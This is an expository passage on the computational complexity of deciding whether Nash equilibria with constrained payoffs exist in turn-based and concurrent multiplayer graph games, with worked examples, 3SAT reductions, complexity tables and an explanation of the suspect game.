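When all players have Büchi objectives, the first job takes polynomial time. To compute W_i, we start with player i's target set and keep adding vertices from which player i can force the token into the set built so far. These are player i's vertices with at least one edge into the set and the other players' vertices whose edges all lead into it. When no more vertices qualify, player i cannot force the token to the target from any vertex outside the set. We delete those outside vertices, together with every vertex from which the other players can force the token to one of them, and repeat the process on the rest of the graph. When there is nothing left to delete, the vertices still in the graph form W_i.

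The second job still looks expensive, since there can be 2^k payoff vectors. Ummels avoids trying them all by using the fact that a Büchi player never minds if the play visits more vertices infinitely often. Enlarging the recurring set U can turn losers into winners but never winners into losers. With fewer losers there are also fewer winning regions to avoid. The algorithm can therefore start with the largest candidates and shrink them only when it has to:

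1. Compute the winning region of every player.
2. Delete the targets of all players who must lose. (A play may still visit them on its way to the cycle, but not infinitely often.)
3. Split the remaining graph into strongly connected components and ignore single vertices without an edge to themselves.
4. For each component C, find the players who have no target in C. They lose if the token tours C for ever. If one of them must win, discard C.
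5. Otherwise, delete from C every vertex that lies in the winning region of one of these losers. If there is nothing to delete, C is a suitable recurring set for every starting vertex from which the token can reach it without entering the losers' winning regions. If something was there to delete, go back to step 3 with what is left of C.

The following game has six vertices and three players. The token starts on s. Player 1 must win, player 2 must lose, and player 3 may win or lose.

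| Vertex | Owner | Possible next vertices | Target of |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | Player 1 | p, q, r | Nobody |
| p | No real choice | s | Player 1 |
| q | Player 3 | s, u | Nobody |
| r | Player 2 | s, t | Player 3 |
| t | No real choice | Itself | Player 2 |
| u | No real choice | Itself | Player 3 |

Player 2 can force a win from r and t, and player 3 can force one from q and u, so W_2 = {r, t} and W_3 = {q, u}. Neither can force a win from s, because player 1 can keep moving the token to p. Since player 2 must lose, the algorithm first deletes t. The remaining graph has two components, {s, p, q, r} and {u}. The algorithm discards {u} because player 1 must win and has no target there, and it needs three rounds for {s, p, q, r}.

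| Round | Component | Losers if the token tours it | Vertices to delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {s, p, q, r} | Player 2 | r |
| 2 | {s, p, q} | Players 2 and 3 | q |
| 3 | {s, p} | Players 2 and 3 | None |

In the first round, players 1 and 3 would both win, but player 2 could leave for t on the first visit to r, so r is deleted. Player 3 then has no target left in the component, so she would lose and could leave for u on the first visit to q. After q is deleted too, no player has a profitable deviation. The answer is yes, and the play s p s p … is the outcome of an equilibrium with payoff vector (1,0,0).

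If player 3 also had to win, the algorithm would discard {s, p, q} in the second round and answer no. That answer is correct because player 3 wins only if the token visits r or u infinitely often. Player 2 would change strategy to avoid r, and player 1 loses once the token is stuck on u.

The deletions never remove a solution. Suppose U is the recurring set of an equilibrium outcome within the thresholds. U contains no target of a player who must lose, so it survives step 2, and because it is strongly connected, it lies inside a single component C. Any player without a target in C has none in U and therefore loses the equilibrium outcome, so U contains no vertex of that player's winning region. Step 5 therefore leaves U intact, and the same argument applies in every later round. The component that the algorithm accepts contains U and has no additional losers, so the route from the starting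 vertex to U is still safe.

The algorithm deletes at least one vertex before each return to step 3, and the components never overlap. Ummels shows that the recursive procedure therefore runs at most n times in total. Finding the components takes linear time, so the whole algorithm runs in polynomial time.

This approach fails for co-Büchi objectives. A co-Büchi player wins if the play visits certain vertices only finitely often, so enlarging U can turn winners into losers, and the token then has to avoid more winning regions. Two suitable recurring sets may lie in the same component although no suitable set contains both, so the algorithm cannot start with the largest candidate and delete only what is certainly useless.

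### What sets the cost for the other objectives

For co-Büchi objectives, computing the winning regions still takes only polynomial time. The slow step is deciding which players win, because there may be exponentially many payoff vectors to try. Once we fix the payoff vector, the rest is easy. To find the cycle, we delete the winners' bad sets and the losers' winning regions, then look for a component that contains a bad vertex for every loser. The token must be able to reach this component without entering a loser's winning region.

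The same now holds for parity objectives. Adding 1 to every priority turns a parity objective into its opposite, so a loser's requirement is also a parity objective. For a fixed payoff vector, the requirements of all players together form one list of Streett pairs, and the algorithm of Emerson and Lei finds a path that satisfies them all if one exists. The 2026 algorithm of Lu, Xiao and Fang removed a second obstacle, the time needed to compute the winning regions. The constrained problem is still NP-complete, since it is already NP-hard for co-Büchi games, but the choice of winners is now the only source of difficulty.

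In Streett games, the set U can be hard to find even for a fixed payoff vector. Each losing player's objective must fail, so the play must violate at least one of that player's Streett pairs, and finding U requires choosing which. The certificate includes U, so checking it doesn't require this search.

Reachability and safety objectives are also hard because the token may be unable to return to a vertex it missed on the stem, the part of the play before the cycle. If the path forks and neither branch leads back, the token can visit the targets on only one of them. On a cycle it can always return, which is why components are so useful for Büchi objectives. With reachability objectives, choosing a route past enough targets can be hard even when the thresholds fix exactly which players win. With safety objectives, the difficulty comes from the losers, since the token must visit a bad vertex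 for each of them.

A certificate is still easy to find, because a short lasso is enough. The checker computes the winning regions in polynomial time and follows the lasso, using the tests adapted to these two objectives. In *The Complexity of Rational Synthesis* (2016), Condurache, Filiot and colleagues prove NP-completeness by writing these tests as logical formulas. They study cooperative rational synthesis, the special case in which one player, the system, must win and the thresholds don't constrain the other players. For arbitrary thresholds, the NP bound follows from a more general algorithm by Bouyer and colleagues. *As Soon as Possible but Rationally* (2024) also lists the cooperative problem with reachability objectives as NP-complete in its survey of known results.

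### Rabin objectives

With Rabin objectives, a memoryless winning strategy for player i is a short proof that a vertex belongs to W_i. The lasso, however, requires a proof that vertices lie outside W_i. There may be no short proof of this, because the coalition against player i has a Streett objective and may need a lot of memory. Listing vertices of W_i in the certificate would not be enough without a proof that the list is complete.

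An algorithm with access to a solver for NP problems can avoid this difficulty. For each player i and each vertex v, it first uses the solver to check whether v belongs to W_i. These kn calls determine all the winning regions. It then makes one more call to check whether there are a payoff vector within the thresholds and a lasso that matches it and avoids the losing players' winning regions. The problem is therefore in P^NP, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with such a solver.

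The last question depends on the earlier answers. Bouyer and colleagues remove this dependence by counting, so that the algorithm can send all its questions in one batch. Let M be the number of pairs (i, v) for which v belongs to W_i. M is not known in advance, so the batch contains one question for every number m from 0 to kn: are there m pairs (i, v), each with a proof that v belongs to W_i, together with an acceptable lasso that avoids all the listed vertices of the losing players?

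The answer for m = M is correct because the list must contain every such pair. With a smaller m, the list may omit a vertex that matters, and the answer may be a false yes. The same batch contains the kn questions about individual vertices. The algorithm counts the yes answers to those kn questions to find M, then uses only the answer for m = M.

Ummels gives an equivalent bound, in which the algorithm makes its queries one after another but needs only a number of them proportional to the logarithm of the input size. It can find M by binary search, using each query to check whether M is at least a given number, and then make the final query. The same bounds hold when some players have Rabin objectives and others have Streett objectives.

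Condurache, Filiot and colleagues show that the problem with Rabin objectives is both NP-hard and coNP-hard, so it is not in NP unless NP = coNP. These lower bounds do not quite match the upper bound.

### Muller objectives, circuits and automata

The complexity of Muller games depends on how the input describes the objectives. An explicit list of vertex sets can be far longer than a list of colour sets. Suppose there are 20 colours with two vertices each, and a player wins if all 20 colours occur infinitely often. The colour list contains one set, while the explicit list contains 3^20 sets, about 3.5 billion, because for each colour the play can visit the first vertex, the second or both infinitely often.

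For coloured objectives, computing the winning regions is already PSPACE-complete, and this step determines the overall complexity. An algorithm can then try every combination of payoff vector and set U in turn, reusing the same memory each time. This takes a long time but needs only polynomial memory, so the constrained problem is also in PSPACE.

The same holds for circuit objectives, where a Boolean circuit with one input for each vertex determines whether the player wins. An input is true if the play visits its vertex infinitely often, and the player wins if the output is true. Circuits can express coloured Muller objectives without a large increase in size, and Bouyer and colleagues derive the upper bound for Muller objectives from the one for circuits. Condurache, Filiot and colleagues describe Muller objectives by Boolean formulas, which are a simple kind of circuit, and also find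 the problem PSPACE-complete.

The problem is much easier with explicit lists. Florian Horn proved that two-player Muller games can then be solved in polynomial time, so an algorithm can compute the winning regions efficiently. If at least one player wins, the recurring set U must be on that player's list, so the algorithm can try every listed set in turn. To cover the case in which everyone loses, it looks for a strongly connected set that is on nobody's list, lies outside all winning regions and can be reached without entering them.

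The search starts with the components of the graph outside the winning regions. Whenever the current set is on a list, the algorithm tries removing each of its vertices in turn and splits the rest into components. Any smaller solution must lie in one of these components. The algorithm searches further only from listed sets, so the number of steps is polynomial in the length of the input. Constrained existence for explicitly listed Muller objectives is therefore in P.

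So far, every objective has referred directly to the game's vertices. If a separate deterministic automaton defines each player's objective, an algorithm has to run all k automata alongside the game. When the game has n vertices and each automaton has m states, the combined graph can have n·m^k vertices. Bouyer and colleagues solve the problem in exponential time for deterministic Rabin automata. Their running time grows as a power of the combined graph's size, and the exponent depends on the number of Rabin pairs but not on that size, so the running time stays exponential even when the graph is exponentially large.

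The problem takes more computation when objectives are written in linear temporal logic, a language for requirements such as "every request eventually gets an answer". Condurache, Filiot and colleagues list cooperative synthesis with these objectives as complete for doubly exponential time, where the exponent is itself exponential in the input size. Two-player synthesis with these objectives has the same complexity, so adding players does not put the problem in a higher complexity class.

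### The complexity of turn-based games

The best-known table of results, by Bouyer and colleagues, gives the complexity of equilibria in games with simultaneous moves. Its upper bounds also hold for turn-based games, which are a special case, but its lower bounds need not. The hardness proof for parity objectives relies on states where two players choose at once, and the turn-based problem has a lower complexity unless the two complexity classes are equal. For Streett objectives, Condurache, Oualhadj and Troquard (2017) point out in *The complexity of rational synthesis for concurrent games* that the general algorithm gives only a PSPACE bound. Ummels's certificate places the problem for turn-based Streett games in NP.

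The table below covers turn-based games with any number of players, all of whom have the same kind of objective. The complexities of the value problem come from Bouyer and colleagues, except those for explicit Muller lists and parity. For parity, the bound from the 2026 algorithm replaces the older one. P-complete problems are the hardest problems in P, so running many processors in parallel probably cannot speed them up much.

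| Objective | Value problem | Constrained existence | Source for constrained existence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | P-complete | NP-complete | Bouyer and colleagues; Condurache, Filiot and colleagues |
| Safety | P-complete | NP-complete | Bouyer and colleagues; Condurache, Filiot and colleagues |
| Büchi | P-complete | P-complete | Ummels; Condurache, Filiot and colleagues |
| Co-Büchi | P-complete | NP-complete | Ummels |
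| Parity | P-complete | NP-complete | Ummels |
| Streett | coNP-complete | NP-complete | Ummels |
| Rabin | NP-complete | In P with parallel NP queries; NP-hard and coNP-hard | Bouyer and colleagues; Condurache, Filiot and colleagues |
| Muller, with colours or a formula | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | Bouyer and colleagues; Condurache, Filiot and colleagues |
| Muller, with an explicit list | In P | In P | Horn's algorithm and the search described above |
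| Circuit | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | Bouyer and colleagues |

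## What makes the problem hard, and when is it easy?

The constrained existence problem is NP-complete for both reachability and co-Büchi objectives, but for different reasons. With reachability objectives, finding a path on which the right players win can be hard even when nobody could gain by deviating. With co-Büchi objectives, the path is easy to find once we know who wins, but it is hard to choose the winners so that no loser can gain by deviating. The restrictions that make the problem easy therefore depend on the objective.

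To show that a problem is NP-hard, we translate every instance of a known NP-hard problem into an instance of it, in polynomial time and without changing the answer. Such a translation is a reduction. Most of the reductions below start from 3SAT. An instance of 3SAT is a Boolean formula made of clauses, each of which joins three literals by "or". A literal is a variable or its negation. The question is whether some assignment of truth values makes every clause true. The following formula has three variables and three clauses (∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not"):

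(A ∨ B ∨ C) ∧ (¬A ∨ ¬B ∨ C) ∧ (¬A ∨ B ∨ ¬C)

Each clause rules out one of the eight possible assignments. For example, ¬A ∨ ¬B ∨ C fails only if A and B are true and C is false. The other five assignments satisfy the formula.

### Reachability: the path is hard to find

We can turn this formula into a reachability game with ten vertices, all belonging to player 0. From the starting vertex, player 0 moves the token to a vertex A or a vertex ¬A. Both lead to a vertex where player 0 chooses between B and ¬B, and both of those lead to a vertex where player 0 chooses between C and ¬C. The token then reaches a final vertex whose only edge leads back to itself. Each play therefore corresponds to one assignment.

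Each clause also has one player, who owns no vertices and wins if the token visits a literal of that clause.

| Player | Target set | Play through A, B, ¬C | Play through ¬A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The starting vertex | Wins | Wins |
| 1 | A, B, C | Wins | Wins |
| 2 | ¬A, ¬B, C | Loses | Wins |
| 3 | ¬A, B, ¬C | Wins | Wins |

The thresholds x = y = (1,1,1,1) require every player to win. A play meets them exactly when its assignment satisfies the formula, so the constrained problem has the same answer as the 3SAT instance.

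No player in this game can gain by deviating, because player 0 wins every play and the clause players never move. Every play is therefore an equilibrium outcome, and the only difficulty is finding a path that visits enough targets. A formula with n variables gives a game with 3n + 1 vertices and 2^n plays, so 50 variables give 151 vertices and more than 10^15 plays.

The reduction works only because the token cannot go back. If the final vertex had an edge to the starting vertex, player 0 could visit A in one round and ¬A in the next, and everyone would win whatever the formula was.

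For safety objectives, we use the same graph, make each clause player's literals their bad set, and require all the clause players to lose.

### Co-Büchi: the threat of deviation makes it hard

Ummels reduces satisfiability to co-Büchi games in a different way. The token now cycles through the clauses forever, and there is one player for each variable. At each clause, player 0 picks a literal from the clause, and the token moves to a vertex that belongs to that variable's player. The token then moves to the next clause, but at a negated literal the variable's player can instead send it to a sink, which it can never leave. The game for the example formula has 13 vertices.

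| Vertex | Owner | Possible next vertices |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 1 | Player 0 | 1A, 1B, 1C |
| Clause 2 | Player 0 | 2¬A, 2¬B, 2C |
| Clause 3 | Player 0 | 3¬A, 3B, 3¬C |
| 1A, 1B, 1C | Players A, B, C | Clause 2 |
| 2C | Player C | Clause 3 |
| 2¬A, 2¬B | Players A, B | Clause 3, sink |
| 3B | Player B | Clause 1 |
| 3¬A, 3¬C | Players A, C | Clause 1, sink |
| Sink | No real choice | Itself |

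Player 0 wins if the token stays out of the sink. Each variable's player wins if the token visits the player's bad set, the vertices for the unnegated variable, only finitely often. Player B's bad set, for example, is {1B, 3B}. The thresholds require only that player 0 wins, so x = (1,0,0,0) and y = (1,1,1,1).

Any route round the clauses would do if nobody could deviate, but deviations rule some routes out. Suppose player 0 always picks 1A, 2¬A and 3¬A, which treats A as true in one clause and false in the others. Player A loses because the token keeps visiting 1A, but at 2¬A player A can send the token to the sink and win. This route is therefore not an equilibrium outcome.

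If player 0 instead picks 1B, 2¬A and 3¬A, players A and C win. Player B loses but cannot deviate, since 1B has only one outgoing edge. This is an equilibrium, and it corresponds to making B true and A false, with either value for C.

The same reasoning proves that the reduction is correct for every formula. Given an equilibrium in which player 0 wins, we set a variable to true if its player loses and false if its player wins. The token never visits a negated literal of a losing player, because that player could move from there to the sink and win. It visits the unnegated literals of a winning player only finitely often. From some point on, the token therefore visits only true literals. Since it keeps returning to every clause, every clause contains a true literal.

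Conversely, given a satisfying assignment, player 0 can pick a true literal in each clause and repeat these choices forever. Any player who loses then has a true variable, so the only vertices of theirs that the token visits have a single outgoing edge. They therefore cannot deviate, and the strategies form an equilibrium in which player 0 wins.

Co-Büchi objectives are a special case of parity, Streett and Rabin objectives, so the problem is NP-hard for these as well.

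### What happens when every result is fixed

The reachability reduction shows that the problem is NP-hard even when the thresholds fix every player's result. In the co-Büchi reduction, however, fixing the results would let us solve the 3SAT instance by setting the losers' variables to true and the winners' variables to false, then checking whether this assignment satisfies the formula.

The same happens in every co-Büchi or parity game. Once we know which players win, we can compute the losers' winning regions and find a suitable path outside them in polynomial time. Reachability games lack this advantage because the token may be unable to return to a target it has missed.

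If the thresholds require every player to win, there are no losers, so we don't need to compute winning regions. Any play that everyone wins is an equilibrium outcome. For Streett objectives, we can find such a play in polynomial time by combining all the players' pairs into one list and using the algorithm of Emerson and Lei. For reachability objectives, however, the 3SAT reduction shows that this case is hard.

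### Counting the players whose results are open

The thresholds x and y often fix the results of some players and leave those of others open. Ummels measures this by the Hamming distance h between x and y, which is the number of positions where the two vectors differ. If x_i ≤ y_i for every player, h is the number of players who may either win or lose, and 2^h payoff vectors lie within the thresholds.

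For parity games, this gives a simple algorithm:

1. For each player who may lose, solve a two-player parity game to find that player's winning region.
2. List the 2^h payoff vectors within the thresholds.
3. For each vector, delete the winning regions of the players who lose under it. Write everyone's requirements as one list of Streett pairs, and use Emerson and Lei's algorithm to look for a path that satisfies them.
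4. Answer yes if the search succeeds for at least one vector.

Suppose a game has 30 players, each with priorities from 0 to 5. Ten players must win, 15 must lose and 5 may do either. The algorithm solves 20 two-player games and then runs at most 2^5 = 32 searches. Each search handles 90 Streett pairs, three for each player. If the thresholds leave all 30 results open, the algorithm may need 2^30 searches, more than a billion.

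This algorithm is fixed-parameter tractable, meaning its running time is a function of h multiplied by a polynomial in n, the size of the game, and the polynomial's exponent does not depend on h. This is much better than a running time such as n^h. For example, if n = 1000 and h = 10, 2^h · n³ is about 10^12, while n^h is 10^30.

The Hamming distance h limits how much computation this algorithm needs, but it does not measure how hard a given question is. Without any constraints, h is as large as possible, yet the answer is always yes.

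It is not clear how far the factor 2^h can be reduced. In the co-Büchi reduction, h is the number of variables in the formula, so an algorithm whose running time grew less than exponentially in h would solve 3SAT in subexponential time. The Exponential Time Hypothesis used to be evidence against such an algorithm, but OpenAI's models refuted the hypothesis, as Moon reported in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (2026). The refutation does not by itself provide a faster algorithm for the games.

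Ummels notes that the problem remains polynomial with any number of Büchi players and a bounded number of co-Büchi players. The algorithm tries every combination of results for the co-Büchi players, rather than every payoff vector. For each combination, it deletes the bad sets of the co-Büchi players who win and the winning regions of those who lose. It then runs the algorithm for Büchi games, also requiring that the cycle visit a bad vertex of every co-Büchi player who loses. This requirement is harmless because enlarging the cycle can only help to meet it. With 37 Büchi players and 3 co-Büchi players, 8 runs are enough, even if all 40 results are open.

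For reachability and safety objectives, the problem is hard even when the Hamming distance h is 0, but it is easier with few players. Recording in the graph which players have won or lost takes at most 2^k copies of the graph for k players and turns the objectives into Büchi objectives. The problem can then be solved in time polynomial in the size of the new graph. A game with 5 players and 100 vertices grows to at most 3,200 vertices.

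### Hardness that comes from two-player games

For Streett, Rabin and Muller objectives, the problem can be hard with only two players and a fixed payoff vector, because we can translate the value problem into a constrained existence problem.

To decide whether player 1 can force a win against player 2, we keep the graph and player 1's objective but give player 2 an objective that every play satisfies. We then ask whether there is an equilibrium in which player 1 loses and player 2 wins, so x = y = (0,1).

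- If player 1 can force a win, there is no such equilibrium, because player 1 would switch to the winning strategy.
- If player 1 cannot force a win, Martin's theorem gives player 2 a strategy that always makes player 1 lose. Together with any strategy for player 1, it forms an equilibrium. Player 1 cannot gain by deviating, and player 2 wins anyway.

The answer to the constrained problem is therefore yes exactly when the answer to the value problem is no. Both players can have the same kind of objective, since each standard kind includes an objective that every play satisfies. This would not be possible if player 2's objective were the opposite of player 1's, because the opposite of a Büchi objective is a co-Büchi objective.

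Reversing the answers swaps NP-hardness and coNP-hardness but doesn't affect hardness for P or PSPACE. The value problem is NP-hard for Rabin objectives and coNP-hard for Streett objectives, so the constrained problem is coNP-hard for Rabin objectives and NP-hard for Streett objectives. The value problem for Muller objectives with colours is PSPACE-hard, so the constrained problem is too.

Ummels also gives a direct proof for two-player Streett games, again starting from a Boolean formula. One player, who wins every play, owns a vertex for each clause and moves the token from there to a literal of the clause. The opponent owns the literals and can move the token from any literal to any clause. The opponent wins if, for each variable, the token visits either both the variable and its negation infinitely often or neither. Two Streett pairs per variable express this condition.

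If the formula is satisfiable, the clause owner can fix a satisfying assignment and always move to a literal that it makes true. The token then never visits both a variable and its negation, so the opponent loses. If the formula is not satisfiable, any memoryless strategy for the clause owner must choose a variable in one clause and its negation in another. The opponent can move back and forth between these two clauses and win. By Klarlund's theorem, the clause owner needs no memory to stop a Streett player from winning, so strategies with memory cannot stop the opponent either.

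We can show that the problem is P-hard for Büchi objectives by a reduction from the circuit value problem, which is to decide whether a Boolean circuit outputs true, given the truth value of each input. The circuit value problem is P-complete even if the circuit has only "and" gates and "or" gates. To turn a circuit into a game, we make each gate and each input a vertex and start the token at the output gate. The token moves backwards, from each gate to one of the gates or inputs that feed into it. Player 1 owns the "or" gates, player 2 owns the "and" gates, and each input has an edge to itself. Player 1's Büchi objective is to reach a true input and stay there for ever.

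Player 1 needs only one winning move at an "or" gate, but at an "and" gate player 2 chooses, so every move must let player 1 win. Player 1 can therefore force a win from exactly those gates whose value is true. For example, suppose the output is an "and" gate fed by two "or" gates, one with inputs true and false and the other with two false inputs. The output is false, and player 2 can make player 1 lose by moving to the "or" gate with two false inputs, so the answer to the constrained problem with thresholds (0,1) is yes. If one of those two inputs were true, player 1 would win from every gate and the answer would be no.

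These results and the algorithms for parity games show which restrictions help.

| Objective | Every result fixed, any number of players | Two players |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability, safety | NP-complete | In P |
| Büchi, co-Büchi, parity | In P | In P |
| Streett | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Rabin | coNP-hard | coNP-hard |
| Muller, with colours | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

### Where two-player parity games stand

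The entries for parity games depend on how quickly we can compute winning regions in two-player parity games. In 2017, Cristian Calude and colleagues found a quasi-polynomial algorithm, whose exponent grows only logarithmically with the number of priorities. *Solving Streett and Emerson-Lei Games with Universal Trees* (2026) gives a running time at most proportional to m · n^(log₂ k) for games with n vertices, m edges and 2k priorities. For 16 priorities this is m · n³, and doubling the number of priorities raises the exponent by one.

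In October 2026, Dorfman and Zwick (2026) still described the complexity of mean-payoff games as a major open problem in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*. That month, *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* gave a quasi-polynomial algorithm for these games, and OpenAI released others. The polynomial algorithm of Lu and colleagues followed in November. It also put parity games in P, because they reduce to mean-payoff games.

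Older algorithms for mean-payoff games take polynomial time only if the rewards are small. They could not settle the question for parity games because the reduction produces very large rewards, up to 100^20 = 10^40 for 100 vertices and a greatest priority of 20. The number of steps in the algorithm of Lu and colleagues doesn't depend on the size of the rewards.

The algorithm begins with discounted games, in which later rewards count for less. It keeps one strategy for each player and calculates what each strategy guarantees against the best reply. Each round changes both strategies and at least halves the largest gap between the two guarantees. Lu and colleagues show that the possible sizes of this gap fall into polynomially many narrow ranges, so after polynomially many rounds the gap is zero and both strategies are optimal. Lu and colleagues then choose a discount so slight that the optimal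 strategies are also optimal for the long-run average.

The running time of this algorithm grows very quickly with the number of random vertices, but parity games have none. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) reports a polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information and mentions no limit on random vertices.

In 2008, Ummels proved that if two-player parity games are in P, then the constrained problem for parity games is fixed-parameter tractable in the Hamming distance. That condition now holds, but previously polynomial-time algorithms were known only for special classes, such as games with a bounded number of priorities or games on graphs of bounded tree-width, which are similar to trees.

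The new algorithm also helps to write down the equilibrium, which requires punishing strategies as well as winning regions. Dorfman and Zwick cite a result by Oliver Friedmann that finding a winning strategy in a parity game is as hard as solving the game from scratch, even if we already know who wins from every vertex. The algorithm of Lu and colleagues produces optimal strategies together with the values, and these strategies also win the parity game.

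The constrained problem for parity games is still NP-hard, so it has a polynomial-time algorithm only if P = NP. Computational Complexity advises readers not to expect AI to settle the P versus NP question soon.

For Streett games, the new algorithm helps only when there are few pairs. The usual translation turns a two-player Streett game with n vertices and k pairs into a parity game with n · k! vertices, so each vertex becomes 24 vertices with 4 pairs and more than 3.6 million with 10. After computing the winning regions, the algorithm only has to choose which pair each loser violates, which gives at most 64 combinations for three losers with four pairs each. The constrained problem for Streett games is therefore in P when the number of players and the number of pairs per player are fixed.

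## What changes when players move at the same time?

When players move at the same time, they may notice that somebody has deviated without knowing who. The punishing strategies for turn-based games depend on knowing the deviator, so Bouyer and colleagues built a two-player game, the suspect game, that tracks every player who could be responsible.

Computer scientists call a game with simultaneous moves concurrent. The token moves between states, and at each state every player chooses an action without seeing the others' choices. A transition table gives the next state for each combination of actions, called a joint move. A turn-based game is the special case in which, at each state, at most one player has more than one action.

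Some systems do not fit the turn-based model. Bouyer and colleagues discuss a wireless channel with two users, who each transmit or wait in every time slot. If both transmit in the same slot, both fail. When each user has the energy for only one attempt, in equilibrium they transmit in different slots and both succeed. Another example is a timed system in which every player picks a delay and the player with the shortest delay acts, so nobody knows in advance whose turn it will be.

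Bouyer and colleagues also assume that players see only the states the token visits, not the actions that led there. They argue that this suits distributed systems, where a component often observes only the effects of the others' actions.

### Who could have deviated?

The following game has three players and six states. The token starts on s, where players 1 and 2 each choose action 0 or 1.

| Player 1's action at s | Player 2's action at s | Next state |
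|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | x |
| 0 | 1 | y |
| 1 | 0 | y |
| 1 | 1 | z |

At y, player 3 moves the token to p or q. Once the token reaches x, z, p or q, it stays there forever. Player 1 wins at p, player 2 wins at q, player 3 wins at x, and nobody wins at z.

Suppose the players plan a joint move m at s and then see the token on a state s'. Player i is a suspect for this step if player i could have brought the token to s' by changing only their own action. In symbols, where Tab is the transition table and m[i ↦ a] is the joint move m with player i's action replaced by a:

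Susp((s, s'), m) = {i : Tab(s, m[i ↦ a]) = s' for some action a available to player i}

The table lists the suspects in the example.

| Planned joint move | If the token is on x | If the token is on y | If the token is on z |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | Everyone | Players 1 and 2 | Nobody |
| (0,1) | Player 2 | Everyone | Player 1 |
| (1,0) | Player 1 | Everyone | Player 2 |
| (1,1) | Nobody | Players 1 and 2 | Everyone |

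If the token moves as planned, every player remains a suspect. If there are no suspects, at least two players must have changed their actions. The definition of a Nash equilibrium excludes such cases because it covers only deviations by one player at a time.

In the play s x x x …, player 3 wins and the others lose. Only the joint move (0,0) leads to x. If the token goes to y instead, player 3 can stop player 1 from winning by moving to q, or stop player 2 by moving to p, but no move stops both. Whichever move player 3 plans, one of the other two can gain by deviating at s, so this play is not an equilibrium outcome.

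Yet neither player 1 nor player 2 can force a win from s or x against all the others, so the winning-region test for turn-based games would accept the play. If the players could see actions, player 3 would know whom to punish, and the play would be an equilibrium outcome.

### How the suspect game works

The suspect game tests whether a given play π is the outcome of a Nash equilibrium. Its two players are called Eve and Adam. Eve tries to show that such an equilibrium exists, and Adam tries to show that somebody would gain by deviating. Each position consists of a state and a set of suspects, which at the start contains all the players. A round has three steps:

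1. Eve proposes a joint move m.
2. Adam sees m and chooses the next state. If he picks the state that m leads to, he obeys Eve.
3. A player remains a suspect only if they were one before and are also a suspect for this step.

The set of suspects never grows, so it eventually stops changing. Eve wins if every remaining suspect who loses π also loses the play that Adam's choices produce. In particular, she wins if no suspects remain.

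For π = s x x x …, Eve has to propose (0,0) at s. Adam picks y, which leaves players 1 and 2 as suspects. If Eve then proposes that player 3 move to p, Adam obeys, and player 1 wins while still a suspect. If she proposes q, player 2 wins in the same way, so Eve loses in both cases.

The play s y p p p …, in which only player 1 wins, is by contrast an equilibrium outcome, because none of Adam's choices lets a suspect do better. Eve proposes (0,1) at s. If Adam picks x, the only suspect is player 2, who loses there. If he picks z, the only suspect is player 1, who wins the original play and so cannot do better. At y, Eve proposes p. If Adam picks q, the only suspect is player 3, who loses there.

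Bouyer and colleagues prove that this works for every concurrent game. A play π is the outcome of a pure Nash equilibrium if and only if the suspect game has a play ρ with the following properties:

- ρ visits the same states as π.
- Adam obeys Eve throughout ρ.
- From every position on ρ, Eve has a strategy that wins, taking into account what has already happened.

For prefix-independent objectives, the last condition means that ρ stays inside Eve's winning region. This includes the positions where Eve has just proposed a joint move, because a bad proposal can lead from a winning state to a losing position.

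To prove one direction, we start from an equilibrium with outcome π and let Eve propose the moves that the equilibrium strategies prescribe. Suppose player i is still a suspect at the end of some play. Then player i could have caused every transition alone, so a single strategy for player i would have produced the whole play against the others' equilibrium strategies. Player i cannot gain by deviating from an equilibrium, so Eve wins.

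For the other direction, Eve follows ρ while Adam obeys and switches to a winning strategy if he stops obeying. Each player plays their own part of the joint move she would propose, which they can work out because her strategy and the states visited so far determine the position in the suspect game. If player i deviates, player i remains a suspect throughout, and Eve's strategy ensures that a player who loses π still loses after deviating, so the others never need to find out who deviated.

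Martin's theorem, that one side can always force its result, does not hold for games with simultaneous moves, but it applies to the suspect game because Adam moves after seeing Eve's proposal. This order also matches the definition of a Nash equilibrium, in which a deviating player may choose a new strategy knowing what the others will do.

### Why it does not become too large

Bouyer and colleagues show that the suspect game needs only polynomially many positions if the input lists the whole transition table, even though k players have 2^k possible sets of suspects.

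Suppose the first visible deviation happens at a state s and leaves a set P of suspects. Every player in P has at least two actions at s, since a player with only one action cannot deviate. The table therefore has at least 2^|P| entries for s alone. Every later set of suspects is a subset of P, so there are at most 2^|P| such sets, which is no more than the number of table entries. With twenty suspects, there are about a million subsets and at least as many entries. For a game with S states and a table of size T, the suspect game has at most (S + T)(1 + (S + T)T) reachable positions.

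In a turn-based game the table is small, and a deviation leaves at most one suspect, the owner j of the vertex where it happened. Adam can then keep changing player j's moves without removing j from the suspect set, but if he changes anyone else's move, the set becomes empty and Eve wins. Eve therefore controls the coalition against player j. If j loses on π, Eve wins exactly when the coalition can keep j from winning, which is the winning-region test.

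### The complexity of concurrent games

The graph of the suspect game is the same for every play π of a given game. When players only win or lose, the only thing that matters about π is which players lose. An algorithm can therefore guess a lasso, work out who loses, solve the suspect game for these losers and check that Eve can answer every deviation from the lasso. The algorithm's complexity depends on Eve's objective, which depends on the players' objectives.

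The table shows the results of Bouyer and colleagues for simultaneous moves beside the complexity of the constrained problem in turn-based games.

| Players' objectives | Eve's objective | Turn-based moves | Simultaneous moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | Safety | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Safety | Several reachability objectives at once | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Büchi | Co-Büchi | P-complete | P-complete |
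| Co-Büchi | Several Büchi objectives at once | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Parity | Streett | NP-complete | Complete for P with parallel NP queries |
| Rabin | Streett | In P with parallel NP queries; NP-hard and coNP-hard | Complete for P with parallel NP queries |
| Streett | Circuit | NP-complete | Hard for P with parallel NP queries; in PSPACE |
| Muller, with colours | Circuit | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
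| Circuit | Circuit | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Deterministic Büchi or Rabin automata | Streett, on the combined graph | In exponential time | PSPACE-hard; in exponential time |

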